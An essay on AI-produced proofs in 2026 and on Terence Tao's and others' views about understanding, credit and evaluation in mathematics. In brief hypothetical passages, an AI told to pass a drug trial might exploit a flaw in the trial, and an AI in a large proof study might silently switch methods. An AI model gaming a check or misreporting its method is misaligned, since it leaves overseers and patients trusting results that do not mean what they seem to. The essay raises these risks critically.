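According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, casually announced on X on July 20 that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Checks in the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle appeared the same day, the Isabelle one in Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz's *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

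The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. At each point, such a map has a Jacobian determinant, a number computed from its derivatives that measures how the map stretches volume nearby. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone within a small neighbourhood. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, again with polynomial formulas. This is easy to prove with one variable, because the determinant is then the derivative, and a polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant has the form ax + b, which has a polynomial inverse.

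The counterexample has three variables. It sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no formula can recover the starting point. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes longer to check by hand, but computer algebra software confirms it in a moment.

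A reader can be certain that the conjecture is false without any idea of where the formula came from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog What's new the day after the announcement, Tao explained why the counterexample looks like a miracle. The formulas have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18, and all of its non-constant coefficients must be zero. There are 1,329 of these (Tao writes 1,299, apparently a slip), while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

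Other people had already found a geometric explanation. Tao wrote his own as an exercise, using as little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as he could. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial, as + bt, by a quadratic one, cs² + dst + et². The product is a cubic:

acs³ + (ad + bc)s²t + (ae + bd)st² + bet³

Most cubics are a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear factor as + bt, and the product of the other two is then the quadratic. So three different pairs give the same cubic, and someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair it came from.

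Another ambiguity is that doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes it by requiring that a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left-hand side is called the resultant, and it is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root, so setting it to 1 keeps the linear polynomial's root distinct from the quadratic's roots. If the coefficients then change slightly, the roots move only slightly, and one can still tell which of them belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is then a map that one can undo near any point but not overall.

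The conjecture forbids that behaviour only in ordinary space, but the pairs that satisfy Tao's condition form a curved four-dimensional space, which no polynomial change of coordinates turns into ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore takes a slice, keeping only the pairs whose product has the coefficient ad + bc equal to 1. If a isn't zero, the two conditions determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. Tao finds polynomial coordinates that cover both cases, so the slice is ordinary three-dimensional space. Multiplication in those coordinates is Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes.

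The 1,329 cancellations now have a reason. Because one can undo the map near every point, its determinant is never zero, and a polynomial in complex variables that is never zero must be constant. Tao's coordinates also account for the three points. The linear polynomial that belongs to (x, y, z) is xs + (1 + xy)t, which is why 1 + xy keeps turning up in the formulas. The shared image (−1/4, 0, 0) corresponds to the cubic s²t − t³/4, or t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), and each point picks out a different one of its factors, up to sign:

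| Point (x, y, z) | Linear polynomial | Quadratic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

Up to symmetry, there are three kinds of slice, and only one turns out to be ordinary space. Tao can verify this by calculation but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He also says he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. This modestly supports the view that AI can help mathematicians understand results faster, as well as produce results they don't yet understand, though Tao still had to decide what would count as an explanation.

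*Jacobian Conjecture*, a later paper by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, shows that some simple properties explain which monomials (products of variables such as x³z) appear in the formulas. It leaves the coefficients as an open problem, whereas in Tao's account they follow from the multiplication. The two explanations evidently differ a good deal in what they let a reader do. Tao's, for instance, suggests trying polynomials of other degrees.

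This case is about as favourable a test of digestion as one could find. The counterexample is a single object that fits on three lines, so a mathematician can check it quickly and spend most of the time asking why it works. A long proof is harder to digest because the reader has to understand a good part of it before knowing which step to ask about.

### Navier–Stokes and the October papers

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 8 was long. The company's agents reached it in 88 hours, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), but they drew on earlier human research, and a dispute about credit followed. Formalization was also expensive. An outsider commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated the computing cost at one or two million dollars.

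People working on the same problem made progress that others could follow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. Buckmaster could explain their main ideas to Tao over the phone, so mathematicians' understanding of the problem may come more from this slower collaboration than from OpenAI's earlier proof.

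Tao had worried in May about a hundred hard results arriving at once, and on October 6 OpenAI released more than 700 papers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, downloaded all the Lean proofs that came with the release and checked that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". One person with a computer could run such checks on the whole release, but reading it would take specialists in every field it touches. Calegari found tremendous ideas in atrocious writing, which suggests that the papers are worth digesting but that the work has hardly begun.

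### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of the prime numbers with the zeta function. He thought it very probable that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Earlier AI work had shown that these zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. It has no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

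Verification took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Alpöge also announced a proof of the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis, but the communities don't mention that proof in their certificate.

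On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a human attempt to prove the generalized hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours. The draft was readable, but its proof didn't yet work, and nobody had read the correct proof that number theorists did have.

Kevin Buzzard, whose questions about Lean proofs had guided the checks, told reporters, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." There are some clues. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose report Torres summarizes, quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge presumably knows a good deal about the strategy because, unlike the people behind most of the October results, he spent months guiding Claude, although he says it "far outpaced" him near the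 end. Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, conclude that proofs like this give people no insight. That is nearly right as a description of November 2026, but "empty" goes too far, because every theorem that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now holds without the assumption, and specialists are already discussing what the new ideas might lead to. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, takes a position closer to Tao's. It calls the proof historic but will not pay until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

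Torres reports that Tao placed the proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?* summarizes him as also saying that digesting the proof would take time and that a human collaborator could help.

### How Tao's emphasis moved

At the start of the year, Tao mostly focused on what AI made easier. He was struck by how easily the GPT-5.2 Pro proof could be redrafted several times, when writing even one readable manuscript used to take so long, and The Decoder recalls his optimism about AI helping to "industrialize" mathematics. In posts from March, Tao (2026) was already comparing AI to cars, but he argued then that good planning and rules had let drivers and pedestrians share the streets and keep the benefits of both.

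On June 21, Tao was still reporting good news. He helps run a project that puts tedious numerical estimates from number theory into Lean, and AI had begun to finish almost every task he posted there within hours. A few weeks earlier, the same tasks had taken skilled volunteers weeks, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026). The warnings became sharper from August, with the expert-talk rule and then the Fields medallists' declaration. In an October interview titled "No More Heroes", which McBurnett quotes, Tao again spoke of an industrial era in mathematics, but now added that "some things are being lost".

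Tao's emphasis has changed, but he has not reversed his views. He had talked about digestion at Stanford in May, before most of these results, and he went on using AI himself. The biggest change was in the supply of proofs. His cautions about AI's limits soon became outdated. After the unit distance result in May, his point about easy Erdős problems was no longer a good guide to AI's abilities. Klowden and Tao's remark in March that formalization was too tedious for systematic use was out of date by June, on Tao's own evidence, and their view that deep conjectures were beyond AI working alone held only until shortly after the summer. His expectations about people have held up better. By the end of November, mathematicians had the kind of verified but unexplained proof that he had anticipated in August, and it was too long for anyone to read.

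## How does Tao expect the values of mathematics to change?

Tao compares the present with the crisis in the foundations of mathematics, which lasted from about 1900 to 1930. Until then, mathematicians had proved theorems about sets and numbers without saying exactly what a set or a proof was. In 1901, Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If this set contains itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does, so the informal rules mathematicians relied on led to a contradiction. By the end of the crisis, mathematicians had explicit axioms and rules of inference. Tao notes that these later allowed machines to check proofs.

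Tao argues that this time the unwritten rules under strain are about values. They cover what counts as a contribution, what earns a reward, when a result is understood, and who or what did the work. He expects that writing these rules down will again leave mathematicians "stronger and more resilient".

The comparison explains why customs that worked for centuries may suddenly need to be spelled out, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The earlier crisis produced rules so exact that a computer can apply them, but Tao says that how to respond to AI is partly a political and ethical question, which logic can't settle. The mathematicians of 1910 also didn't have to deal with companies that had a commercial interest in the answer.

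### What Tao wants mathematicians to reward

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something, and more for exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. For most other changes he points to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which came out on June 2, 2026 with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. Sloman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that it grew out of a workshop of about 60 researchers and policymakers in Leiden the previous autumn.

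The declaration sets out values its authors want to preserve. For example, proofs should give understanding as well as certainty, and nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow an argument. Its 23 recommendations address individual mathematicians, mathematical organizations, not-for-profit funders and policymakers. Sloman says the most important include public funding and legal resources to help universities keep up with companies.

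Tao quotes five of the recommendations with approval. One is that authors should disclose their use of AI and other software. He thinks it is essential that authors not feel driven to use AI secretly for fear of criticism. He discloses that he used it for his own essay to search the literature, draw diagrams, autocomplete text and turn his slides into a paper. Another recommendation is to keep credit and responsibility with people, so an author can't blame the software for a mistake. The others are that mathematicians should track down sources left uncredited in AI output, make referees' work easier, and help the public judge claims about AI.

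The recommendation on refereeing is that authors disclose their use of AI, give precise references and, where feasible, provide formal proofs. Tao goes further in his comment on it and wants the profession to change what it rewards. That change is probably more important, because disclosing the use of AI doesn't give anyone a reason to read the result.

Tao cites *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) on why this change is overdue. David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, describes a profession in which mathematicians get no credit for definitions, writing exposition counts against them, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He considers a preprint built around new definitions his most innovative work, but he never submitted it to a journal. Instead he used one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem, and the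 paper with that solution made his reputation.

Other mathematicians did use the definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book, so the profession could recognize good work that it didn't reward. Bessis also once announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. These are one man's recollections, but they show how a quick claim can discourage slower work, and Tao fears AI will do the same on a much larger scale.

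### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They had drafted the text in about a week, and Tao regretted that there was no time to consult as widely as was done for the Leiden Declaration. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that about 8,000 people had endorsed the text by late September.

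The medallists complain that companies use famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians use them to measure how well they understand the surrounding subject. Companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work. Teachers choose problems to develop students' skills, which an answer from a machine doesn't do. The medallists also fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground".

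That last fear is about fruitful problems, which can run short even though there are infinitely many problems. In a post of September 8, Tao (2026) compared this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean. Anyone can ask for the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi, but the answer would teach nothing. A fruitful problem has connections to other questions and is neither too easy nor impossible for known techniques. Tao thinks AI companies are mining such problems in a "non-renewable" way. Willison (2026) quotes the end of the thread, where Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising ideas.

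"Non-renewable" seems too strong, since solving one problem often suggests others. But if AI solves problems faster than people can digest the solutions, good problems could become scarce for a while.

Calegari gives a precedent from before AI, the classification of the finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify them in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, though one case took another two decades. Calegari considers the classification a great success but also a failure, because most mathematicians turned elsewhere once the famous problem was gone, even though rich questions remained. He mentions it in reply to Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists who signed the declaration. Duminil-Copin had found that OpenAI claimed in its October papers to have settled every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

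The precedent supports the medallists' worry, but it puts much of the responsibility on mathematicians. Calegari points out that they have far more control over how they hire, publish and train students than over trillion-dollar companies, and he wants them to focus on what they control. He wants people to rework the AI proofs, as Gorenstein and two colleagues did for the classification, and to look for the paths that the proofs bypassed. He also wants departments to reward this work when hiring. The medallists accept that the profession must adapt but don't say how, so Calegari's proposal adds to their declaration more than it contradicts it.

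The medallists don't tell the companies exactly what to do either, but an advisory group of mathematicians did so later that month. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 survey replies, asks the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

### Math 2.0

Tao gave his fullest account of the alternative in a lecture at Caltech on October 9. He uses "Math 1.0" to mean the way people organized mathematics when proofs were scarce. In Math 2.0, as he describes it on his blog, AI tools would help sustain the mathematical community and the role of mathematical understanding in applying mathematics to the real world.

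In the lecture, Tao claims that further blind optimization of problem solving alone is now harmful. 文婷 (2026) explains his reason in *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至*, a Chinese account of the slides. Tao likens open problems to lighthouses, which guide people as they explore the land around them. A failed or partial attempt can teach more than the answer does. But if an AI supplies the answer early and only answers earn credit, people have little reason to keep exploring. Tao can still use AI to solve problems himself without contradiction, because the harm also depends on the existing reward system.

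To show why understanding matters outside mathematics, Tao imagines asking an AI for a cancer treatment that will pass a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The AI produces a mixture of unknown chemicals. A model predicts that the mixture kills cancer cells, Lean verifies the mathematics, and the treatment passes the trial. But nobody knows how the AI found the mixture, or whether it took advantage of a flaw in the trial. Tao asks whether a patient would want at least one expert to understand the drug, the mathematics behind the model, or the AI.

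Many patients would, though they already accept general anaesthetics, whose workings doctors don't fully understand. The example is persuasive mainly because the AI was told to pass a trial, which isn't quite the same as curing people. Like Sahai's fusion plant, it is therefore more relevant to applied mathematics than to an unread proof in number theory.

### One method, a thousand problems

Tao still has high hopes for AI. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he thinks it could let mathematicians specialize as people in industry do. Until now, the same few people have usually had to frame a problem, plan an approach, carry it out, check it and write it up. If AI and formal verification filled the gaps in their skills, each could do the part they are good at. But if AI only produces strategies and nobody checks them, the result is a flood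 of untested ideas. Tao's rule of thumb is that the stricter the checking, the more automation one can put to good use.

He also hopes for a new kind of research. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that in November he told an audience at Harvard that mathematicians are like doctors who have only ever had case studies. With AI, they might apply one method to a thousand problems and see how often it works, as in a drug trial. He joked that this would currently take a thousand graduate students.

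In a study like that, a proof could be useful even if nobody read it, because it would be one data point, much like one patient's recovery. Suppose an AI tries one method on 1,000 conjectures about networks. It proves 120 of the 300 conjectures about networks without loops (40%), but only 30 of the other 700 (about 4%). A mathematician would then suspect that loops get in the way of the method and would look for the reason.

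This seems compatible with Tao's demand for explanation, as long as the authors are clear about what they are publishing. They could give an expert-level talk on how they chose the conjectures, what the method is and where it succeeded. That talk would justify publishing the pattern, but presenting one of the 150 theorems as an advance in its own right would require an explanation of its proof. The pattern would still need an explanation too, so the study would mainly give mathematicians a good question.

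The checking would also have to establish that each proof relies on the method under test. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not which method it relies on, and an AI that got stuck might have switched to another. Mistranslated statements could also badly distort the success rate. If 50 of the 1,000 formal statements were trivially true by mistake, they could account for a third of the successes. The failures would have to be reported too, because a success rate is meaningless without them. Tao complains that public reports of AI results often leave out the failures, the number of attempts and the computing cost.

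### Students, and the case for refusing AI

In his August essay, Tao calls for tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians, because the purpose of the training is not to produce correct homework. At Harvard he advised students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose to get a job done. He leaves most of his coding and literature searches to AI and does the mathematics himself.

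The Harvard advice suits an experienced mathematician better than a beginner. Tao can judge the results of a literature search because he has spent decades reading the literature, but a student who has never done a search can't yet know what they might lose. Limits set by a teacher seem safer for beginners. 文婷 reports a comparison that supports this. People have to choose to exercise once food and transport are plentiful, and Tao thinks a doctorate will be worth doing for similar reasons, as training in absorbing hard material and asking good questions.

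Max Weinreich goes much further than Tao and thinks mathematicians should refuse AI altogether. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, he starts from a position close to Tao's. He values papers because they certify that an author came to understand a piece of mathematics completely, and he thinks that with AI they no longer do.

Tao and Weinreich disagree about what to do next. Tao would shift some of the prestige of proving a result to the people who verify and digest it. Weinreich replies that checking large numbers of AI papers "sounds boring", and expects companies to offer to automate refereeing too. Weinreich also argues that reading papers can't replace writing them, because mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. Weinreich finds Tao too optimistic and calls him a "determinist", meaning someone who assumes that mathematicians will have to use AI to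 keep up.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair, because Tao's working hypothesis is about what AI can do, and the Leiden Declaration, which he endorses, states that mathematicians can choose whether to adopt AI. The point about boredom applies to refereeing but much less to finding a better proof, which mathematicians have always enjoyed.

Weinreich's point about writing is harder to answer. If people learn mathematics by writing it up, then someone who only reads AI proofs will understand less than past mathematicians who wrote up their own work. The best reply is that digestion can include writing, as it did when Tao wrote his account of the Jacobian counterexample. Weinreich dismisses that post as a report of AI-generated thoughts, and compares writing it to a novice playing two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. But the chatbot's help, as Tao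 describes it, left him much more to do than relay messages.

Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and to value AI-free papers more highly in promotions. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) warn that blanket bans would not permanently stop the use of AI and might lead mathematicians to hide it, which is the outcome Tao most wants to avoid. Extra credit for AI-free papers carries the same risk, because a committee can't easily check whether a paper was written without AI.

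### Measuring understanding

If solved problems no longer show who understands what, mathematicians need something else to reward. In *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematics videos, proposes academic credit for new "motivated explanations", which answer the question "how would you think of that?" A proof may open with a definition that seems to come from nowhere. In a motivated explanation, the author introduces the definition only after showing the reader the problem it addresses, and may start with a slightly wrong idea and then repair it.

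Sanderson admits to a bias, since explaining is his job, though his income doesn't depend on academic credit. He points to the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*. Gowers said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without the medal.

Sanderson's test is to ask whether the reader can see where each new idea comes from. It works quite well on Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample, where it identifies the step he could settle only by calculation.

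However, the test applies to an explanation, not to the person who submits it. "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations," Sanderson writes, so people will have to judge them. If departments simply counted explanations, applicants could have AI write dozens, and the count would soon be no better than a count of theorems.

Hiring committees already have a similar problem. They have relied on a journal's prestige as a sign that a paper is good, and on good papers as a sign of ability. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* warns that both links are rapidly weakening. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians who met in October, suggests that job applications might include explanatory videos or statements about communication, but AI can help to produce those too. The report's better idea is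 that papers should cite whichever account of a result will help the reader most. Some citations would then go to the best explanation instead of the first proof, without a committee having to measure the quality of explanations.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring and graduate training to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. This fits Avigad's view of understanding as a set of abilities, because an examiner can ask for something the candidate hasn't prepared. With the two proofs that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, for example, an examiner could ask what happens to n³ − 4n when n is even. Someone who has memorized the check of six remainders has to start again, but someone who understands the factorization will see that this is (n − 2)n(n + 2), a product of three consecutive even numbers. That is 8 times a product of three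 consecutive whole numbers, which is divisible by 6, so n³ − 4n is divisible by 48.

A candidate who tried to game such an examination by preparing for every likely question would learn a good deal of mathematics. A live conversation with unpredictable questions is therefore a better measure than any count, as long as the candidate can't consult an AI during it. It might also have exposed weaknesses that existed before AI. Calegari says he has often seen mathematicians at every level fail to explain to someone just outside their field why their work is interesting.

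Oral examinations take up experts' time, which is already short. Weinreich proposes that anyone who shows they understand a paper as well as an author would could become its co-owner, even after publication, but concedes that explaining a whole paper fully often takes an entire graduate course. Oral examinations also favour quick talkers over the slower thinkers whom Sahai fears mathematics will lose. Departments could reserve long examinations for a few finalists, and send some questions a day ahead for candidates to answer in person. Seeing other mathematicians use someone's ideas would be stronger evidence than any interview, but this usually happens too late to help a person looking for a first job.
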